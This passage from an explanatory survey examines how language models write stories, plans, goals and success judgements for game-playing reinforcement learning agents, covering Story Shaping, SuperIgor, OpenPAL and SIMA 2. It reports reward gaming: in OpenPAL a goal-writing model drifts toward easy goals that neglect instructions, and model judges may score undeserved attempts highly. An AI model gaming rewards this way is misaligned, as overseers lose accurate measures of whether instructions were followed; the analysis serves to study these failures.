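The researchers gave ChatGPT the opening description and asked what the man would do before going to work. In one answer, he takes a shower in the bathroom, gets dressed, checks his wallet and keys, and perhaps has a cup of coffee. The table shows how the method processes this story, using simplified triples and an invented reward of 1 per match.

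| Triple from the story | What happens in the game | Story reward |
|---|---|---|
| (you, in, bathroom) | The agent goes south | 1 |
| (you, take, shower) | The agent takes a shower | 1 |
| (you, wear, clothes) | The agent gets dressed | 1 |
| (you, check, keys) | The agent picks up the keys, which adds (you, have, keys) | 0 |
| (you, drink, coffee) | The game contains no coffee | 0 |

The agent never earns the reward for the coffee, but it isn't penalised either. The other triples are still available, and it can still win. The keys are an example of a false negative, because the agent did roughly what the story describes but the relation in the triple was different.

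The size of the reward matters because the detour delays the win. Peng and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, so a 5-point win is worth 2.39 if the agent goes straight to work and wins after 7 steps, but 0.93 if it takes the detour and wins after 16. If the three story rewards arrive after 1, 3 and 6 steps and are 1 point each, they add 2.16, which makes the detour worth 3.09, more than the direct route. At half a point each, the detour is worth 2.01, so an agent that maximises reward will skip the shower.

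### Everyday routines

In the first experiment, people wrote the stories. Peng and colleagues trained agents with and without a story in 9:05 and in two games they made, one about buying clothes and one about getting medicine for a cold. They ran each trained agent 20 times. The "commonsense score" counts points for particular optional actions.

| Game | Commonsense score, with story | Commonsense score, without | Steps, with story | Steps, without |
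|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | 3.90 of 4 | 0.40 | 16.30 | 7.25 |
| Shopping | 3.70 of 4 | 0.90 | 12.35 | 6.30 |
| Doctor | 6.70 of 8 | 0.70 | 19.15 | 14.30 |

Both kinds of agent won 100% of runs in the first two games and 95% in the third, though the agents with a story took longer.

The commonsense score measures less than its name suggests. In 9:05, agents earn two points for taking a shower and two for eating a Pop-Tart, exactly the two things mentioned in the story for this game. They earn nothing for getting dressed, which is at least as sensible before work. The score shows that the agents learned to do what their stories mentioned, but not that they gained any wider common sense.

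Human judgement is a more independent check. Thirty people read pairs of game transcripts and chose the one that showed more common sense and knowledge of social norms. They preferred the agent with a story by 64% to 9% in 9:05 and by 67% to 8% in the shopping game, and the rest saw no difference. In the doctor game the split was 54% to 23%, which was not statistically significant. The raters were about evenly divided on which transcript was easier to understand, and some said the shorter one was easier to follow.

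### Recognisable characters

The second experiment used LIGHT, a fantasy text game platform, to test whether stories could give agents different characters. Peng and colleagues wrote one story each for a thief, an adventurer, a thug and a "bum", all ending in the same meadow. The thief takes gold from a manor and a sermon hall, and the adventurer collects weapons and takes treasure from a dungeon. The thug kills a watchmaker who once cheated him, and the bum picks up some donations on the way out.

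Raters read a character's name and two transcripts, one from the agent trained on that character's story and one from an agent trained on another character's. They picked the right agent 58% of the time for the thief, 63% for the adventurer, 73% for the thug and 65% for the bum. They picked the wrong one between 12% and 24% of the time, and otherwise couldn't tell. Every agent reached the meadow in every run.

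People could therefore recognise the characters, though the wording of the stories made this fairly easy. An agent that collects a sword, a shield, armour and a bow looks like an adventurer, whatever else it does. Also, only 29 people took part, but the percentages for the first three characters imply 31 to 33 judgements each, so some people must have judged the same character more than once.

### Stories written by ChatGPT

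In the third experiment, ChatGPT wrote the stories, and 34 new raters compared the resulting agents with agents trained without a story. The raters again judged which agent showed more common sense and knowledge of social norms.

| Game or character | Preferred the story agent | Preferred the baseline | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | 71% | 14% | 14% |
| Shopping | 63% | 25% | 13% |
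| Thief | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Adventurer | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Thug | 65% | 12% | 24% |

In the shopping game, ChatGPT's story mentioned a mall directory, which the game does not have, and trying on clothes, which the game allows. The story agent found the store without a directory and tried the clothes on before paying, while the baseline paid immediately. The story agents won every test game.

The exact percentages for 9:05 fit 10 raters for the story agent, 2 for the baseline and 2 undecided. A sign test excludes the undecided raters and gives the probability that 12 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 2, which is 2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹², or about 0.039. This is just under the usual limit of 0.05. If one of the ten had chosen the baseline, the probability would have been 0.15. The shopping percentages fit 16, 24 or 32 raters, which give probabilities of 0.18, 0.08 and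 0.04. Peng and colleagues mark the shopping result as significant, but on a sign test it is significant only with 32 raters. They found no significant preference for the thief.

At least ten people rated each pair of transcripts, so the 14 raters for 9:05 must all have read the same pair. The test therefore measures agreement about two particular playthroughs and does not show whether another training run would produce equally sensible behaviour.

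According to the paper's appendix, ChatGPT would not write a story for the thug because it could not discuss violence, but it did write one for the bum. The results list a thug and no bum, so the thug's row may be mislabelled.

### Why the errors did so little harm

Because the triples have no order, some of ChatGPT's mistakes disappear before training. In its story for the bum, for instance, he goes west from the road to reach a ruined house full of gold, but on the map in the prompt the house is to the north and a dungeon is to the west. An agent that followed the story as a plan would have walked into the dungeon. A triple for the gold in the house contains no directions, and the agent can find its own way there.

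Triples that match nothing are also harmless in these games, because the agent can earn the other rewards on the list without them. Impossible goals did little damage in ELLM for much the same reason. The game reward still comes only from winning. Added rewards can change which behaviour is best overall, but these agents kept winning.

Harrison and colleagues had already found that an unmatched event can cause harm. They removed single events from Quixote's tree to imitate events with no counterpart in the game. Most removals made no difference, but when they removed withdrawing money or buying either kind of medicine, the agent stole instead. Buying takes an extra step, because the character must first ask for the item, and the agent loses a point for each step. The story reward had made the longer route worthwhile. An unmatched event is therefore harmless only if the agent's quickest alternative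 is acceptable, which in 9:05 means skipping the shower.

Exact matching also has a drawback, since any difference in wording removes the reward. ChatGPT can also write triples directly, and one of them placed a sack of gold in the "Semon hall", which does not match the game's Sermon hall. Another placed the gold bars in the manor, where they are from the start, so an agent trained on that triple could earn the reward by noticing the gold and would earn nothing more for taking it. Looser matching would accept the misspelling, but a threshold that is too low can produce false matches, as in the example of the robber with the gun.

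The experiments also tested only mild errors. Peng and colleagues did not vary the share of wrong triples, so we can't tell how many an agent can tolerate. The games were short, with a limit of 50 steps for the everyday routines. In LIGHT, the prompt gave ChatGPT the whole map and every relevant object, so its stories were unlikely to mention things that did not exist.

In these tests, ChatGPT wrote no story that recommended something possible but clearly bad, and its stories contained no violence because it refused to write any. The method itself offers no protection against a bad story. The thug's story, which a person wrote, includes a killing, and a transcript from the experiment shows an agent hitting the watchmaker.

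The original 9:05 contains a trap of this kind. The man is a burglar who killed the homeowner the night before, and if he goes to the office, security guards seize him. The opening description reveals none of this, so a writer model will naturally describe an ordinary morning. The mistake did not hurt the agents' performance because their version of the game counted reaching work as a win.

### Later work on characters and stories

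Follow-up work at Georgia Tech mostly gave the agent better information than an unaided story would contain. In *Dialogue Shaping*, Zhou, Peng and Riedl (2023) gave one ChatGPT session a game's layout and winning conditions, and had a second session question the first. The second session wrote triples from the answers, which included the fact that killing a dragon required a sword from the artillery room. In one game, an agent with these triples first reached the best possible play after about 10,000 training steps, compared with about 90,000 for an agent without them. However, someone had to give the first session a correct account of the game, and the agent learned from the triples what it needed to win rather than a manner of playing.

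In *Thespian*, Cui, Peng and Riedl (2023) trained one agent to play several characters. The agent receives a learned code, similar to a prompt, that indicates which character to play. With the thief's code, it completed 92.9% of the thief's actions and 3.8% of the adventurer's. With the adventurer's code, it completed 4.3% of the thief's actions and 99.1% of the adventurer's. An ordinary agent trained on both sets of rewards mixed the two characters, completing 88.2% of the thief's actions and 68.6% of the adventurer's.

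The researchers then froze this agent and added a small module that learned to combine the two characters into a "rogue". On two of three maps it learned the new role within 1,500 steps, while retraining the whole agent took about 15,000 and damaged its performance as a thief and an adventurer. *Thespian* is good evidence that one agent can keep characters apart, but it did not test how well a generated story defines them, because the researchers set all the rewards by hand to keep the experiment controlled.

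Cui, Peng and Riedl (2024), in *A Mixture-of-Experts Approach to Few-Shot Task Transfer*, combined separate policies for known roles with an untrained policy that could learn what a new role required. The combined agent earned more reward in the new role before any practice, and then learned the role faster. *Ambient Adventures* (2023) used stories ChatGPT wrote about imaginary play to guide an agent, and text games to model the events.

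More recent research trains language models directly on stories, without triples or a judge. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a model trained further on 6,000 stories about human characters. Its assistant took on preferences that the characters showed only through body language and manner, and the stories had more influence when the characters resembled the assistant. Story Shaping's triples would probably miss such hints. But it is harder to predict what a model will learn from whole stories than from a list of triples, which a designer can read before training starts.

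Stories can be less effective teaching material than other documents, even for language models. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), fiction featuring well-behaved AI systems was much less effective at reducing misaligned behaviour than synthetic documents written for that purpose. The paper gives several possible explanations, including that the documents contained more information about how an AI should act and that the AI in the fiction was often not the main character.

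### Whose customs a generated story passes on

Riedl (2016) used the term "machine enculturation" for teaching a society's values to machines, and suggested stories as a practical way to start. When a language model writes the story, it is less clear which society the values come from. ChatGPT's three answers for the game 9:05 included showering, drinking coffee, brushing teeth, exercising and answering the phone. The prompt did not name a country, so the model supplied a default morning routine.

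Research on other generated text suggests that such defaults tend to be Western. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) reviews a study in which prompts that named no culture produced text closest to that of Western regions. In *Fabula* (2026), a study of a writing tool, writers reported that characters came out white and middle class when the writers had deliberately left race and class unspecified. One writer used gender-neutral terms and still got a white man in his forties.

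Naming a culture in the prompt helps only partly. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) found that the social norms GPT-4 wrote for stories from different cultures were mostly not wrong, but they were too generic. They also seemed less stereotypical, but the stereotypes returned when researchers asked GPT-4 to predict whether people from a given country would agree with a norm. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) found both sameness and cultural stereotyping in the plots of 11,800 stories from GPT-4o mini, most of them written for a named nationality.

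The Story Shaping experiments could not have detected this kind of bias. Peng and colleagues recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk and required them to be native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. These raters probably share many of the customs in ChatGPT's stories, so their approval is weak evidence that people elsewhere would find the same morning sensible. A test would need raters from several countries and stories by local writers for comparison. According to the National Academies, Riedl has said that different cultures will need different agents, but that leaves open who decides what each agent learns from.

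## Having a language model write plans and revise them from results

An agent that follows a story can skip an event that does not fit the game, because the rewards for the other events do not depend on it. In a plan, a missing step can make later steps impossible. To make an iron pickaxe in Crafter, the agent needs wood, a table, a wooden pickaxe, stone, a stone pickaxe, coal, a furnace and iron, in roughly that order. If the plan omits the wooden pickaxe, the agent can't collect stone, and every later step fails too.

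Plans are still worth using for long tasks, where a reward that comes only at the end is too rare to learn from. If the policy receives "collect wood" first and "place a table" later, it can learn a short behaviour for each and reuse "collect wood" in every other task that needs wood.

### Why the plans have gaps

*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) measured how accurately Codex, the language model that also suggested the goals for ELLM, listed the requirements for items in Minecraft. Codex left out a requirement for 35% of items and added a wrong one for 42%. On 37 common items that lead to better tools, it added a wrong requirement for only 8% but still left one out for 26%. One plausible reason for the omissions is that people who write about a game seldom mention the steps every player knows.

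A language model can also make planning errors by assuming that a game works like a similar one. In *CrafterDojo* (2025), a language model planning how to get a diamond in Crafter followed the conventions of Minecraft and treated the table and furnace as objects to pick up and carry. In Crafter they stay where the player puts them, so the agent had to keep track of them and walk back.

A survey, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), describes correcting mistaken plans by supplying the missing knowledge or by using feedback from play to expose an unmet requirement. Feedback does little if the language model only reads about its failures. In *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a small Qwen model write down the requirements for Minecraft items, then compared ways of correcting them. They used a text version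 of the game in which a controller carries out every valid instruction perfectly. The table shows the share of 67 items whose requirements were right at the end.

| Who corrects the requirements | Normal rules | Altered rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 53% | 13% |
| The language model, told of its failures | 57% | 30% |
| A program, using the agent's experience | 97% | 97% |

When the agent obtains an item, the program records what the agent used up. If mining, crafting and smelting have all failed repeatedly for an item, the program discards the item's listed requirements and tries those of similarly named items that the agent has already obtained. After several failed revisions, it treats the item as one that may not exist and removes it from the requirements of other items.

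This method keeps the corrections in a table outside the language model and leaves both the model and the controller unchanged. SuperIgor, the system for training agents on generated plans, trains both the language model that writes the plans and the policy.

### From an instruction to a list of subtasks

SuperIgor's predecessor, IGOR, needed much more human preparation. In *Instruction Following with Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in Virtual Environments*, Volovikova, Skrynnik and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on instructions paired with correct plans. The model wrote plans using a fixed set of subtasks. For example, it would turn "Vanquish a pair of undead and gather water" into two zombie fights and a trip to the water. A program checked each subtask and gave the agent a reward of 1 for completing it.

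SuperIgor starts with an empty list of subtasks and has no labelled plans or checks on individual steps. For each training instruction, the writer model (Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters in the main experiments) receives the current list and names the subtasks that the instruction directly asks for, and the program adds any new ones. Showing the model the existing entries makes it less likely to write "gather wood" for one instruction and "collect timber" for another, which the policy would have to learn as separate skills.

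At this stage, the entry for "forge a stone pickaxe and mine coal" contains just two subtasks, making the pickaxe and collecting coal. The steps leading up to them come from a separate graph of prerequisites.

### Keeping only the links the model repeats

To build the graph, the program asks the writer model several times for each subtask which others on the list must come first. It then repeats the questions with only the subtasks the model named at least once. If the model names subtask r as a prerequisite in k out of N answers, the estimated probability of the link is p̂ = k/N.

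A high proportion could be luck when N is small, so SuperIgor uses the lower end of a Wilson confidence interval, a standard range for an uncertain proportion:

LB = [p̂ + z²/(2N) − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The program keeps the link if LB reaches a threshold. For ten answers, z²/(2N) is 0.192 and the denominator is 1.384, so the two cases work out as follows:

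- With 9 "yes" answers, LB = (0.900 + 0.192 − 0.267) / 1.384 ≈ 0.60.
- With 5 "yes" answers, LB = (0.500 + 0.192 − 0.365) / 1.384 ≈ 0.24.

Volovikova and colleagues do not report the number of queries or the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, nine answers out of ten would be enough, and eight would narrowly miss, with a bound of 0.49. More queries make the bound less cautious: 90 out of 100 gives 0.83. (The published pseudocode adds up the counts from both rounds but divides by the number of queries in one, which could give a proportion above 1. The actual program presumably counts differently.)

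The Wilson bound removes links that the model names only occasionally, but it can't remove a wrong link that the model names every time. A model that applies Minecraft's rules to Crafter may give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. A strict threshold also removes some true prerequisites that the model mentions only half the time.

### Expanding and sorting the plan

The program then takes the subtasks that an instruction asks for and adds their prerequisites, the prerequisites of those, and so on. Suppose the graph contains these links:

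| Subtask | Prerequisites |
|---|---|
| Place a table | Collect wood |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | Collect wood, place a table |
| Collect stone | Make a wooden pickaxe |
| Collect coal | Make a wooden pickaxe |
| Make a stone pickaxe | Collect wood, collect stone, place a table |

For "forge a stone pickaxe and mine coal", the expansion produces six subtasks. A topological sort, which puts each item after everything it depends on, could give this order: collect wood, place a table, make a wooden pickaxe, collect stone, make a stone pickaxe, collect coal. Collecting coal could also come before collecting stone. If the graph contains a loop, such as wood requiring an axe and the axe requiring wood, no valid order exists until the program removes a link.

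As published, the algorithm includes each subtask only once, so the sorted plan does not specify how much wood to collect. The policy has to learn when it has enough.

The system writes several plans for each instruction, based on different possible prerequisites, and an agent may have to learn up to 20 of these plans. Before training begins, the researchers fine-tune the writer model to reproduce the plans from this procedure.

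### Learning one new skill at a time

During play, the policy receives the game's image and an embedding of the current step, but not the rest of the plan. It has one extra action, DONE, which replaces the current step with the next one. The agent earns a reward only when it passes the CrafText benchmark's check for completing the whole instruction.

The policy therefore has to discover both how to do each step and when to move on. No judge scores individual steps, so the agent can't get a false positive reward for one. The agent can skip a useless step by choosing DONE immediately. But a missing step is harder to handle, because the agent has to find the missing behaviour by trial and error while its input names some other step.

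To make rewards more frequent, SuperIgor uses a curriculum:

1. The agent starts with plans that contain exactly one skill.
2. For each skill, the program computes the share of successful episodes among all episodes whose plan includes it.
3. When this share reaches 70%, the skill counts as mastered.
4. The agent then practises every plan that contains at most one unmastered skill.

In the example above, the agent would first learn to collect wood. The plan for a table would then contain only one new skill, and the wooden pickaxe would come next. The full six-step plan becomes available once it contains at most one new skill. By then the agent can usually reach the unfamiliar step, so it has a realistic chance of a reward.

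The researchers tried mastery thresholds from 50% to 90% in a version of CrafText that gives the agent symbols instead of images, and 70% worked best. They suggest that a lower threshold moves the agent on before its skills are reliable, while a higher one keeps it practising easy skills for too long.

### Teaching the writer model which plans work

After training the policy for 2.5 billion steps, the researchers test ten plans on 50 random seeds each. A plan's score is its success rate. For each instruction, they form pairs of a better and a worse plan and fine-tune the writer model on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The paper gives the loss for a pair as

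L = −log σ(β[log π(x⁺ | q) − log π(x⁻ | q)])

where q is the instruction, x⁺ and x⁻ are the better and worse plans, π is the probability that the writer model gives a plan, σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β is 0.5. The usual form of DPO also compares these probabilities with those of a frozen copy of the model, which discourages large changes.

If the model gives both plans the same probability, the loss is 0.69. If the better plan's log probability is 2 higher, the loss falls to 0.31, and if it is 2 lower, the loss rises to 1.31. Training reduces the loss by making the better plan more likely relative to the worse one. Only the order of the two scores matters, so a plan that succeeds 20% of the time on a hard instruction can be a good example if the alternative succeeds 5% of the time.

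DPO seems to suit the task. On a validation set, agents had a success rate of 0.11 with the original writer model, 0.21 after DPO, and 0.18 after GRPO, a method that uses the scores themselves as rewards. The number of unsolved instructions fell from 234 to 166 with DPO and to 175 with GRPO.

The scores are quite noisy, however. For a plan that succeeds about 77% of the time, 50 attempts give a standard error of about 6 percentage points. In the paper's example, plans for the stone pickaxe and coal instruction succeeded between 68% and 86% of the time. The best plan rose steadily to the top of the writer model's ranking, and the weakest stayed at the bottom. The 18-point gap between them is about twice the standard error of the difference, but for many pairs between those extremes, the order of the scores must be close to chance.

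In the next cycle, the fine-tuned model ranks the existing plans by the probability it assigns them, and the policy trains on the top group. The revision consists of choosing among the first cycle's plans, without rewriting them. If every plan for an instruction lacks the same prerequisite, this procedure cannot add it, whereas Lee and colleagues' program can record a new requirement as soon as the agent encounters it.

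### What two cycles achieved

The main experiments ran two cycles, totaling 5 billion steps of policy training. The oracle agent in the table trained on human-written plans with the same curriculum. The other baselines had no SuperIgor plans. Scores are the share of successful attempts, and the ranges are from the paper.

| Instructions | SuperIgor, first cycle | SuperIgor, second cycle | Baselines | Oracle |
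|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single goals | 0.34 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.10–0.19 | 0.56–0.65 |
| Combined goals | 0.06–0.07 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Combined goals, reworded | 0.09 | 0.20 | – | – |
| New combinations | – | 0.12–0.17 | – | 0.22 |

The plans clearly helped, but on combined goals SuperIgor was no better than the baselines until the second cycle, and even then it failed about four times out of five. Rewording the instructions barely changed its success rate.

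SuperIgor's lead on single goals may be larger than the table shows. A separate table on compute use lists success rates of 0.03 and 0.06 for two baselines that received only the instruction. The figures may differ because the strict versions of these baselines had to choose DONE at the right moment, while the lenient versions ended automatically. SuperIgor needed about 32 more hours of computing time than the baselines because of the work on the writer model.

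Volovikova and colleagues argue that agents generalise better from generated plans than from human-written ones, because SuperIgor's agent practises several plans for each instruction and the oracle practises only one. On new combinations, the oracle's success fell by about half, from 0.43 to 0.22, and SuperIgor's fell by between a fifth and two fifths. But the oracle still scored higher, and the score of an agent that starts at 0.21 has less room to fall. A better test would give the oracle several human-written plans per instruction.

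### Which parts of the system mattered

The researchers removed one part of the system at a time and measured success on single goals. These runs were separate from the main experiments, so the full system's figures differ slightly from those reported there.

| Version | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Without DPO | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Without the initial fine-tuning on plans | 0.25 | 0.13 |
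| Without the skill curriculum | 0.08 | – |
| Without the prerequisite graph | 0.06 | – |

The graph and the curriculum made by far the biggest difference, and neither worked without the other. The graph supplies the order of skills that the curriculum needs. DPO added 0.06 in the second cycle, a useful but much smaller gain. Without the initial fine-tuning, the agent got worse in the second cycle, possibly because the writer model's probabilities were then a poor guide to which plans to keep.

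Another experiment tested whether the second cycle helped only because the policy had more practice. With the writer model fixed, success rose from 0.26 to 0.32 by 5 billion steps, then stayed at about 0.30 through 15 billion.

| Version | Combined goals, training | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed writer model, longer training | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Fixed writer model, weak plans removed | 0.34 | 0.10 |
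| Full system with DPO | 0.36 | 0.17 |

Removing plans with low scores gave most of the improvement on the training instructions but none on new combinations, while DPO improved both. This is the best evidence that training the writer model has a benefit beyond selecting good plans, although it rests on one comparison. The full system reached 0.36 on combined training goals here but only 0.21 in the main experiments after the same number of steps. The paper does not explain the difference, so the figures can be compared within this table but not across the two experiments.

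In a longer run of 10 billion steps, the researchers counted a subtask as mastered if the agent could complete it at least 70% of the time. With the curriculum, the agent mastered 14 subtasks using human-written plans, including every mining achievement from wood to iron, and 12 using the writer model's first plans. With human plans but no curriculum, it mastered only 5. For learning individual skills, then, the first generated plans were nearly as good as the human ones, and the order of practice mattered more than who wrote the plans.

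### Choosing the writer model

The choice of writer model changed the results considerably. Volovikova and colleagues used each of five models to generate a new graph and new plans, then trained an agent on them. The table shows success on the training instructions.

| Writer model | Success |
|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 0.43 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.35 |
| NextCoder 32B | 0.26 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.22 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.14 |

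The numbers in the model names are billions of parameters. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but size didn't reliably predict performance across families, since NextCoder did worse than a Qwen model less than half its size.

The researchers compared the models' subtask lists with hand-labelled skills and found more missing and spurious subtasks in Phi-4's list than in Qwen's. They also counted redundant subtasks, such as synonyms. Phi-4 produced 25 of these and Qwen produced one. Mistral missed only two skills, the same number as Qwen, but it produced 59 redundant subtasks and nine spurious ones.

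Phi-4, Mistral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b produced so many subtasks that the agent would have had more goals to learn than with the original instructions. The researchers considered it impractical to run the full system with these models. Mistral's case suggests a list can cover nearly everything and still be useless for training. But weak models tended to have several faults at once, so the comparison does not show how much each fault contributes. Loops in the graph seemed less serious, since a program can find and break them.

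A designer could run this check before any policy training. Labelling a few dozen instructions by hand takes far less time than days of practice with plans that turn out to be unusable.

### When feedback rewards easy goals

*Building Open-Ended Embodied Agent via Language-Policy Bidirectional Adaptation* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenPAL, whose agent plays Contra, a shooter in which teams fight until one survives. A writer model (ChatGLM with 6 billion parameters) turns a teammate's order and a description of the situation into a goal by choosing values for some of 68 attributes. For example, before joint training, it turned "Get down, stay hidden" into a goal of lying prone and keeping still.

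The researchers first trained the two parts separately. The writer model learned from examples by GPT-4. The policy learned to fight and survive from game rewards, and then to pursue goals, with a reward at each step for moving closer to the goal:

r = ‖g − s₍ₜ₋₁₎‖ − ‖g − sₜ‖

Here g lists the goal values and sₜ lists the values of the same attributes in the game at time t. The reward is positive if the last step made the two lists more similar.

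In the second stage, the researchers trained the policy and the writer model together. The policy practised the writer model's goals, and the writer model earned rewards when the agent completed them. As a result, the writer model moved towards goals that were easy for the agent to complete but neglected the instructions, and the agent's high completion rate reinforced this shift.

OpenPAL has two safeguards against this. For instructions where the researchers know which part of the goal is essential, the writer model gains 2 points for including that part and loses 2 for leaving it out. For "Stop!", a sensible essential part would be a speed of zero. The researchers also reset the writer model periodically so that it can't drift too far from the instructions. Completion drops suddenly at each reset, then recovers, and tends to settle at a better level over several rounds.

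Joint training mainly improved completion for goals with two to four parts, because goals with one part were already easy and those with five or more remained too hard. Some of the writer model's goals also became more demanding. For example, after training, the goal for "Engage enemy! Rush and fire" included causing heavy damage, which the earlier version had left out.

It is unclear how well the safeguards worked. During joint training, the writer model chose the agent's own attributes more often and other players' attributes less often. Zhai and colleagues explain that the agent can't directly control other players, so the model includes their attributes only when necessary. But a drift towards easy goals would produce much the same shift. The results for joint training cover completion rates, the mix of attributes and a few examples, but not how often the final goals match the instructions.

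SuperIgor is less prone to this problem because the writer model does not define success. In OpenPAL, the agent succeeds by reaching the generated goal, so an easier goal can earn both parts more reward. In SuperIgor, the agent must pass CrafText's check for the original instruction. If a plan leaves out the coal in "forge a stone pickaxe and mine coal", an agent that follows it exactly gets no reward.

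The check protects only the parts of an instruction that it covers. If an instruction also asked the agent to stay near the trees, and the check did not cover this, DPO could favour plans that ignored it. DPO can also favour plans that are easy for the current policy over ones that would work better later. Volovikova and colleagues describe this as a kind of automatic curriculum, since it promotes plans that the agent can learn from early. But a sound plan that requires a skill the agent has not yet mastered gets a low score, and may drop out of the pool before the agent is ready for it.

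### Finding the cause of a stall

When SuperIgor stops improving, it is hard to tell whether the plans or the policy is the cause. Suppose all ten plans for an instruction fail on every seed. They may all lack a prerequisite, or they may be correct but require a skill the policy has not learned. The scores are zero in either case, so no plan ranks above another and DPO gets no training signal from that instruction.

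Human-written plans help to show whether, on average, an agent's failures come from its plans or its training. An agent that masters only five skills with correct plans and no curriculum has a training problem, but the large gap between models that write the plans shows that poor plans can also limit an agent's performance. To investigate one failed instruction, a designer could give the trained policy a human-written plan. Success would suggest that the generated plans were at fault, but failure would be harder to interpret, because the policy might have the necessary skills and still be unable to follow an unfamiliar plan.

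The system that Lee and colleagues built tries every type of action for an item before it treats the listed requirements as the cause of failure. This works well with a capable controller. With a weaker one in a 3D version of Minecraft, the system learned none of the requirements for items made with redstone, the game's material for circuits, because the controller could not gather the large quantities needed to test them. The agent therefore never made any of these items. When the researchers supplied the correct requirements, the same controller succeeded 75% of the time, so the immediate cause of failure was the missing knowledge.

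## Letting a language model set the tasks and score the attempts

A language model wrote SuperIgor's plans, but a person wrote the checks that determined its rewards. In some other systems, one model proposes the tasks and another decides whether the agent completed them, so the method can in principle run in any game that shows a picture on a screen. The risk is that nothing outside the models corrects a wrong judgement. *SIMA 2* reports the most ambitious test of this approach in commercial-style 3D worlds.

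### How SIMA 2 trains on its own attempts

The agent first learned from human gameplay, then from tasks with hand-written tests. For the self-improvement stage, the SIMA Team placed it in worlds it had not trained in and ran this loop:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, proposes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from the current state, such as "Gather the berries".
2. The agent attempts it.
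3. A separate Gemini model, the judge, receives a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100 against a written rubric. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The agent trains on the scored attempts, and the next round starts with the improved agent.

The task setter runs alongside the game and can change the instruction during play. Designers steer it through its prompt. For example, if the prompt includes the agent's latest scores, the task setter can propose more of the kinds of tasks the agent does badly on.

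The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and how directly, so unnecessary actions lower the score. The SIMA Team calibrated it on a small set of attempts that people had compared in pairs, adjusting the judge's prompt until the scores agreed with people's preferences. These comparisons can only correct the order of the scores. If the judge gave every video 20 points too many, it would still rank each pair correctly, but more failures would pass the threshold of 50. The team also collected yes-or-no success ratings from people, which could test the threshold, but does not report how often the judge agreed with them. It also does not specify the learning algorithm for this stage, so it is unclear what the agent learns from low-scoring attempts.

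### Results in ASKA

The first experiment in ASKA, the Viking game, used a fixed set of tasks to separate the effect of practice from the effect of the task setter. The tasks included picking up sticks, putting out a campfire, walking to a rain collector and opening the menu of a workshop hut. At first the agent scored at least 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it scored at least 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours.

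All of these scores came from the judge that also supplied the training reward. The agent learned to earn much higher scores, but some of the gain could come from behaviour that the judge wrongly scores highly. The comparison with people is even weaker, because a player may lose points for looking around on the way to the berries. The SIMA Team used a more independent test, based on screen-reading programs, to measure the original agent in ASKA, but it does not report how the improved agent did on that test.

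In the second experiment, the task setter chose what to practise, with a prompt that favoured gathering, crafting, menus and building. The original agent struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, which looks quite different from those in its training games. The task setter assigned extra practice with the menu, and the agent eventually learned to use it.

People then gave the improved agent instructions for working through the game's technology tree, the chain of items and buildings that leads to summoning a first villager. It got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour. This is the best evidence that the agent learned real skills, because a scoring error could not have produced the shelter. However, people chose the steps, so the result does not show that the agent could plan them. The team also did not compare this agent with one that had practised only the fixed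 tasks, so we can't tell how much the task setter contributed.

### Practice in generated worlds

The SIMA Team ran the same loop in Genie 3, a model that generates 3D worlds an agent can move around in. The agent practised mostly on finding objects in city scenes, such as a lollipop in a candy store. The team then tested it in natural landscapes, where one task was to reach a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the landscape tasks.

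The agent had not practised in the landscapes, so memorising the city scenes can't explain its improvement there. But the same judge scored both sets, and a habit that earns undeserved high scores in a city could do so in a forest too. Human raters would be a natural check, since a generated world has no ordinary game state for a program to read.

### When outside tests disagreed

A similar loop made an agent much worse in *GameBoyWorlds*. Ashok and colleagues had Gemma 4, an open model from Google with 31 billion parameters, propose tasks from the screen, attempt them and judge its own success. After each attempt that Gemma judged successful, the program returned it to the starting point, pressed a few random buttons and had it try again. The researchers then trained a model to imitate the attempts that passed this second round.

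Ashok and colleagues tested the trained agent with hand-made completion checks that compare screen images. Average success fell from 40.7% to 22.6%, and in Pokémon Crystal it fell from 36% to 4%. They suspect that the model misjudged which attempts had succeeded. Performance also fell more in games the agent had not practised, which suggests that it had adapted too closely to the training games. This result does not contradict SIMA 2's gains, because SIMA 2 had much more preparation, with human gameplay for the agent and human preferences for the judge. But every attempt in the Game Boy training set had passed the model's own judgement, and only the outside checks revealed the drop in performance.

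One alternative is to generate the game as well as the task. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) describes Script2Play, in which a coding agent writes small games, tasks for them and programs that check the game's state for success. Each game must pass five audits, and the system discards any game that three rounds of repair don't fix. The coding agent also writes a scripted player for each game. A model trained on 150.3 hours of this scripted play did better on public game benchmarks than models trained on thousands of hours of human play. Those benchmarks are independent of the generated checks, so the result is good evidence that the skills transfer. However, the method can replace a video judge with this kind of check only in the games it writes, not in existing commercial games.

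### An earlier version in a text kitchen

Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, tested an earlier form of the loop, called LMA3. ("Autotelic" agents set their own goals.) The agent plays CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen, for 25 steps at a time. ChatGPT has three jobs:

- As goal generator, it reads the previous attempt and up to 60 goals the agent has reached before. It then writes a harder goal and splits it into two to four of the known ones.
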